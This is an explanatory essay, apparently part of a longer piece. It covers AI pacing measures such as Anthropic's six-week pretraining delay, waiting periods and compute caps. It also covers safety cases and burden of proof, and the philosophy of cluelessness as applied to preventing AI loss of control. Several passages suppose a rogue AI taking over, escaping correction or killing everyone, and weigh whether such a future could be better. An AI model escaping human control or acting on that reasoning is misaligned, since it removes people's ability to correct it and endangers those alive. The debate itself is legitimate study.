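In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the announcement came in a sequel to a September essay calling for a slowdown. The delay will last at least six weeks, from November to January, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). It is meant mainly to protect the model's weights, the numbers anyone would need to copy it, and to improve the model's alignment. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but he thinks pausing AI development altogether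 is neither possible nor desirable.

In a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Amodei also said that Anthropic would try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to make later ones more capable, and he proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days. The group expects these waiting periods to have a larger effect if developers keep to them throughout the period of rapid progress. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a cap on the share of computing power that companies use to make AI more capable.

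| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 60–90-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 15% cap on computing power, from January 2027 | An "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI | About a year |

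These estimates come from one group's model and are very uncertain. They also cover only how much time each measure adds, and the value of that time depends on how people use it. By the same arithmetic as before, a delay of two and a half days would lead to at most about 425,000 additional deaths. Lowering the risk of extinction by 0.005 percentage points would offset that. Anthropic could plausibly do this if better security stopped a reckless rival from stealing a dangerous model, because that benefit would last much longer than the delay. But two or three days are not enough to find out whether a superintelligence would be safe. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and that slowing down for so long would probably require an agreement with China, because America's lead is much shorter than that.

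A reader of StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. If so, the delay barely slowed the company and added little safety. Outsiders could judge this better if the company said what evidence would make it wait longer.

### Who has to prove what

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, says companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. A full safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and industries such as aviation and nuclear power rely on them. The paper describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" because new and unexpected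 behavior at each level of capability makes them hard to do rigorously.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out how the company handles a model during research, internal use and public release. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports that a model must pass a safety review before each new stage, and that the company will stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026). This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead, although the company judges whether they have met it.

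How heavy should that burden be? In the worked example, if the only choice is between building now and never building, building is better when the chance of catastrophe *p* satisfies

50 × (1 − *p*) > 100 × *p*,

or when *p* is below one third. If a catastrophe is worth −1,000 instead of −100, *p* has to be below about 5%. The developer therefore doesn't need to prove that an AI is certainly safe, but does need stronger evidence the worse a catastrophe would be.

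When nobody can show whether *p* is above or below the limit, the AI is built if critics have to prove danger and stays unbuilt if developers have to prove safety. Arrow and Fisher's reasoning favors making developers prove safety, because a society can reverse a mistaken decision to hold back but not a mistaken decision to build an uncontrollable AI. This is a good reason even for someone who thinks the AI is probably safe. It is weaker if holding back would also be hard to reverse, and it supports waiting only while there is something to learn.

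Westover doubts that companies could meet such a burden honestly. He says nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors under pressure to let progress continue would have to rely on unprincipled judgments and might approve dangerous models. He would rather slow research now, for example by banning the use of models less than six months old for AI research, than wait for auditors to object to a particular model. He also accepts that strict auditors might stop development for too long.

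MIRI's proposed international treaty would put a much heavier burden on developers. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban training above a certain amount of computation, and restrict research that leads toward superintelligence, until people could build superintelligence safely, which they say might take decades. They concede that the treaty would give up useful AI and America's lead, and create some openings for authoritarian abuse, but they consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. The treaty would be a long wait for information if safety research made steady progress, but its supporters would have to defend it as a permanent ban if that research made none.

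In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose a different test. They worry that officials and executives approve AI systems under time pressure, sometimes using documents that an AI wrote and nobody fully understands. They would require the person making the decision to show sufficient understanding of the system, the argument for its safety, and the decision, including how it was framed. That person would have to explain these things, reason and make predictions about them, challenge them and revise them, and also list what they do not understand and say whether it matters.

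Barrett and colleagues applied the method to a fictional robotics company and to the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but they have not yet given anyone the tests of understanding that it calls for. Understanding a system also doesn't make it safe, since someone might understand that an AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone. And people can use things safely without understanding them. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone found out how it works, but they could see how it affected one patient and decide not to give it to the next.

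If nobody could stop a superintelligence, there would be no later case in which to apply what people learned from the mistake. Barrett and colleagues suggest that knowing people cannot understand a very advanced AI could itself be useful. Under their method, an executive who could not predict what an AI would do once people could no longer correct it would have to say so in writing and explain why building it was still acceptable.

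## Whether not knowing undermines the case for caution too

An executive who decided not to build the AI could also be asked to explain that decision. Nobody can foresee what the next thousand years would be like, whether people kept control of their machines or lost it. If not knowing the consequences is a reason against building the AI, it may be an equally good reason against holding off.

The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that nearly everything people do raises this problem. Anyone who judges an act by its consequences has to count all of them, and most lie in a future nobody can foresee. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) illustrates the point with Johann Kühberger, a priest who reportedly said that as a boy he had saved another boy, Adolf Hitler, from drowning in the Danube. Lenman concluded that people who want their acts to have good consequences are clueless, meaning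 they have no basis for saying whether an action's total consequences are better or worse than those of the alternative.

### When unknown effects cancel out

Greaves answers part of this problem in *Cluelessness* (2016). Suppose someone stops to help an old woman cross the road. Both then get home at slightly different times and delay other people by a few seconds, which can change which child a couple conceives that night. The child will do things that another child would not have done, and so will its descendants. Greaves doesn't expect these effects to actually cancel out. If 10,000 later effects each add or subtract 1 at random, the total will on average be about 80 away from zero, far more than the benefit of 1 to the old woman.

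The later effects do cancel out in expected value, though. Helping her might lead to the birth of a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but so might walking past, and nobody has a reason to think one is more likely than the other. Each later effect therefore has an expected value of zero, and helping is still worth 1. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it is harmless.

Lenman rejects this reasoning because it relies on the principle of indifference, which gives different answers when people divide up the possibilities differently. Greaves replies that the principle is safe to use when every possible effect of one choice has an exact counterpart for the other, even if nobody can yet say in general when it is safe. This seems right for the old woman, though *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* disputes it, arguing that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails.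 Greaves's reply also answers one weak argument against caution, that keeping control of a superintelligence might accidentally lead to some horror in the year 3000. Losing control might do so too, so the two possibilities cancel out.

People face complex cluelessness when they have some reasons to think that one act would have better long-run effects than another, and different reasons to think that its effects would be worse, and don't know how to weigh these reasons against each other. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out bed nets to protect children from malaria. Saving children's lives may increase the population, or reduce it if parents respond by having fewer children, and a larger population may be good or bad. The arguments that the world has too many people aren't symmetrical with the arguments that it has too few, so we can't assume that they cancel out.

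Preventing a loss of control looks much more like giving out bed nets than like helping someone across the road. An escaped AI might permanently replace people with something worthless. But people who kept control of a superintelligence might use it to make a tyranny permanent, or to treat animals or conscious machines cruelly on a vast scale. Each possibility has specific reasons behind it, and the two are not symmetrical.

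### From bed nets to extinction

Mogensen assumes that a person in this position has evidence too poor to support single probabilities, so they take a range of probabilities seriously. He also assumes that they follow the maximality rule, preferring one act to another only if it has a higher expected value on every set of probabilities in that range. He compares the bed-net charity, which can save a young child's life for about $4,500, with a charity that grants wishes to seriously ill children for about $7,500 each. Saving a life is obviously better than granting a wish if nothing else changes. But saving lives could also slightly raise or lower the chance of human extinction, and on some of the probabilities that effect outweighs everything else. Someone who follows the rule and cares only about the total good therefore need not prefer the bed nets.

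Mogensen doubts that work aimed directly at preventing extinction does better, because nobody has good evidence that such work, including work on the dangers of AI, achieves its ultimate aim. Researchers have since tested many safety methods on real AI systems, but those tests can't measure effects that unfold over thousands of years.

Mogensen claims only that nobody can rule out the maximality rule, not that it is correct. The rule is open to Elga's objection about turning down both tickets. Maximin is stricter, but Mogensen thinks reason "surely does not require such extreme pessimism". He is even inclined to believe that the bed nets are better, but he doesn't know how to defend that belief without understating how little people know about the long run.

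### DiGiovanni's intervals

DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, adds that there are many outcomes no one has ever thought of. His argument concerns impartial altruists, who want to do the most good and count everyone equally, however distant in space or time. They need to compare whole futures, but some futures fit no category they have, and they know the rest only by vague categories such as "a misaligned AI takes over". That category includes both a future in which the AI fills the galaxies with paperclips and one in which it leaves people a hundredth of everything it can reach.

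DiGiovanni therefore replaces the single expected value with an interval. It contains the expected value under every reasonable way of filling in the details, and one act is better than another only if it does better under all of them. Suppose the value of trying to prevent a loss of control runs from −10 to 40, and the value of not trying runs from −20 to 30. The intervals overlap, but whether either act is better depends on how the figures pair up:

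| How the details are filled in | Trying | Not trying | Which is better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, first way | 40 | −20 | Trying, by 60 |
| Case 1, second way | −10 | 30 | Not trying, by 40 |
| Case 2, first way | 40 | 30 | Trying, by 10 |
| Case 2, second way | −10 | −20 | Trying, by 10 |

In case 1 neither act is better overall. In case 2 trying is better, although the intervals are the same, because the unknown details raise or lower the value of both acts together. Similarly, a salary of 110 is better than a salary of 100 in the same currency, even if nobody knows what the currency is worth. Overlapping intervals therefore leave us clueless only if the unknown details also change which act is better.

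Case 1 isn't a tie, either. If two acts were exactly equal, adding 1 to either would make it the better one. Adding 1 to trying in case 1 gives 41 and −9, and still neither act is better. So a small extra argument for or against caution doesn't change the result.

DiGiovanni thinks real decisions about AI are like case 1. His example is research on AI control, which aims to stop AI systems from doing damage even if their goals are bad. He considers four kinds of long-run future, which belong to rogue AI, relatively benevolent humans, relatively malevolent humans, or none of these. In one version, the research lowers the chance of the rogue-AI future by 2 percentage points. One of those points goes to the benevolent humans, 0.1 to the malevolent ones and 0.9 to the remaining possibilities. If the four futures are worth 0.7, 2, −0.2 and 0, the research is worth

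(−0.02 × 0.7) + (0.01 × 2) + (0.001 × −0.2) + (0.009 × 0) = 0.0058.

If the benevolent humans' future is worth only 0.2, the total is −0.0122 and the research does harm. In another version, the research makes a rogue AI more likely, perhaps by making companies complacent. DiGiovanni says he pulled the figures "out of thin air", and his point is that nobody has a reason to prefer other figures.

The first of these reversals depends on a judgment that many people would reject, that a universe run by rogue AIs is worth more than one run by fairly benevolent humans. Someone could hold that view if they count the AIs' own welfare and wonder how well humans would treat other minds. If the rogue AIs' future is worth nothing, the research comes out slightly ahead, at 0.0018, even when the humans' future is worth only 0.2. The risk of backfiring is harder to dismiss, because it doesn't depend on unusual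 values. But it is a reason to doubt a particular project, and it doesn't show that losing control might be just as good as keeping it.

In *Cluelessness*, a later summary of the argument, DiGiovanni (2026) argues that we cannot assume the outcomes nobody has thought of cancel out, as the unknown effects of helping the old woman do, because any new discovery breaks the symmetry. Suppose someone campaigning for the welfare of conscious machines realizes that public sympathy could help a hostile AI take over. They should probably change their view of what else they have missed, but nobody knows by how much. People also find some ideas sooner than others. Those who like to act think of reasons to act, while those who spend their time with worriers hear about more dangers. Dominitz and Manski's residual state left some choices unranked for a similar reason.

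### Going with a best guess

The most direct reply is that people can still assign a probability. *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (Lewis 2023) treats complex cluelessness as having a fragile credence, one that further thought or evidence could easily change. Irving's 50% is a good example. On this view, a person who is 52% confident that keeping control would make the long run better can act on that figure while expecting to revise it. Greaves thinks a reply of this kind may be right, though she suspects that something deeper is going on.

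According to DiGiovanni, Lewis also argues that people's guesses need only be slightly better than chance. If one future is better than another by 100 and a person picks the right one 51% of the time, following their guesses gains

(0.51 × 100) − (0.49 × 100) = 2

on average. DiGiovanni objects that nobody has tested such guesses about the very long run. Biases might make them right 49% of the time, which would turn the gain into a loss of 2. Good forecasts of elections and wars are some evidence that careful guesses are worth having, but he thinks it unclear how to weigh that evidence against the biases.

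DiGiovanni's objection is fair, but it could apply to everything. Greaves notes that choosing a career, having children and going to war also involve conflicting reasons that nobody knows how to weigh. Most people use their judgment in such choices, and someone who was always paralyzed by them would seem unwell. DiGiovanni answers that people understand these matters far better and have a record of getting them right. He would suspend judgment only when the answer depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details.

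It is hard to say where that point lies. *The Train to Arbitraryland* (2026) questions whether anyone can draw the line clearly, and notes that people would not be clueless about a button that was certain to cause catastrophe overall. Rinard argues in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision* that the intervals can't be as wide as possible either, because people who had no evidence and spread their credence over everything from 0 to 1 could not, in some cases, learn from experience. A defender of cluelessness therefore needs intervals wide enough to block a decision about AI but not so wide that they block decisions about careers. DiGiovanni has given reasons to expect such a gap between the two cases, but has not shown how large it is.

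With a best guess, someone can use expected value again, but this helps the case for caution less than it may seem to, because the stakes in the very long run are so large that they decide the answer. If the possible gains and losses are equal, the person should try to keep control when they think there is a 52% chance that doing so turns out better, but not when they think the chance is 48%. A case for caution that rests on the far future therefore depends on an estimate that could cross 50% after a few hours of reading.

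### The people who are alive now

A more ordinary reason to fear losing control is that it might kill everybody. Lowering the chance of this by five percentage points would save an expected 400 million people who are already alive, and we can tell that this is good for them without forecasting the distant future.

For DiGiovanni's impartial altruist, that isn't enough. If the long-run difference could be anything from a trillion lives saved to a trillion lost, adding 400 million lives gives a range from about 1,000.4 billion saved to 999.6 billion lost, and the altruist still can't say which option is better. The harm to people now alive can settle the choice only for someone who sets the distant future aside or gives these people a special claim.

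One response to cluelessness is to ignore the effects one is clueless about and act on the rest. DiGiovanni says that someone who accepts this should arguably put near-term causes first. The difficulty is choosing what to ignore. Someone who counts only human deaths this century will want to prevent extinction, but someone who also counts farm animals might notice that extinction would end factory farming and be much less sure.

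The claims of people alive today are a better basis for caution. A health minister has a duty to the people of her country, whatever their descendants will do. A driver must not run over a pedestrian, even if he has no idea whether the pedestrian's great-grandchildren will do good or harm. In *Musings on non-consequentialist altruism under deep unawareness*, DiGiovanni himself finds it intuitive that people need much less knowledge to refrain from something evil than to set out to do good. A company about to launch an AI that might kill everyone is more like the driver than like a charity choosing between projects, so its ignorance of the distant future doesn't excuse it from the duty not to endanger people.

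But almost everything people do endangers somebody slightly, and we allow many of those things, such as driving. So this reply still depends on an estimate of how dangerous the launch would be, which means turning ignorance into a probability. The estimate only has to cover the next few years or decades, which makes it easier to argue about, though estimating the danger is still hard. Christiano and Greenblatt, for instance, think many people might survive a takeover.

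The reply also gives a clearer answer about losing control of a superintelligence than about building one, since Bostrom's calculation, which counted only existing people, often favored going ahead after a short delay. Someone who leaves the distant future out of the judgment loses the main reason to think a long delay is worth the lives lost in the meantime.

### Who would use the options

People who don't know what is good in the long run could try to leave the decision to others who will know more. If humans stay in control, their descendants can correct today's mistakes, including mistakes about what matters. Being able to correct mistakes would be useful on many views of the future, so it seems people don't have to choose one.

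Arrow and Fisher's argument for leaving the canyon unflooded has the same appeal, but it assumes that whoever decides later will use the new information well. Suppose a future in which an AI has taken over is worth 0. If people keep control, there is a probability *h* that they eventually bring about a future worth 100, and otherwise they lock in one worth −100. Keeping control is then worth

100 × *h* − 100 × (1 − *h*) = 200*h* − 100,

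which is positive only if *h* is above one half. If all anyone can say is that *h* is between 30% and 80%, the value runs from −40 to 60, and the cluelessness is back. Keeping the option would be safe at any *h* if people could always return to 0, but future people could make irreversible mistakes too.

So the argument does rely on an unstated claim that human control tends to be good, or at least better than what would replace it. That claim has some support. Most countries have abolished slavery and many have banned asbestos, and both changes depended on someone being able to object and get the decision reversed. But people also invented factory farming, and animals can't object. The value of keeping control also depends on who has it, since few people would want to preserve a cruel dictator's ability to correct his mistakes.

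DiGiovanni adds that even if waiting and thinking led people to a better plan than doing nothing, that plan might not be better than what they would have done without the extra thought. The two plans might be another pair that nobody can rank. More knowledge helps only if it narrows the intervals enough to show which plan is better.

Someone can defend keeping control without any forecast by saying that people have a right to decide their own future, even if they decide badly. This respectable view is close to Pettit's objection to living under a master who could interfere at will. But a person who cares only about how well the universe goes has no reason to accept a moral claim about rights. That person could still look at the record and conclude that human control is the better bet, but this would be a judgment about the long run.

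### What cluelessness leaves standing

Someone who accepts all of DiGiovanni's argument can still say that nobody could correct the AI after losing control of it, that it might kill everyone alive, and that it would be wrong for a company to impose that danger on people who never agreed to it. DiGiovanni says that duties such as honesty and virtues such as compassion can still guide people when the total consequences can't. Such a person can also support testing, security and safety rules for the sake of people living now.

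People who accept that the outcome is unknowable have to give up the claim that preventing a loss of control makes the whole future better in expectation. They also have to give up the argument that a tiny reduction in the risk is worth more than saving millions of lives because trillions of people might one day exist. They may even have to accept that they have no stronger impartial reason to give to a charity working on AI than to one that grants wishes to sick children.

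People who think the outcome is unknowable can't conclude that losing control makes no difference, because being unable to rank two acts doesn't make them equally good. They also can't use cluelessness only against caution. A developer who says that nobody can know whether holding back would be better in the long run can't also say that AI should fill the galaxies with happy minds, and that every year of delay is therefore a tragedy.
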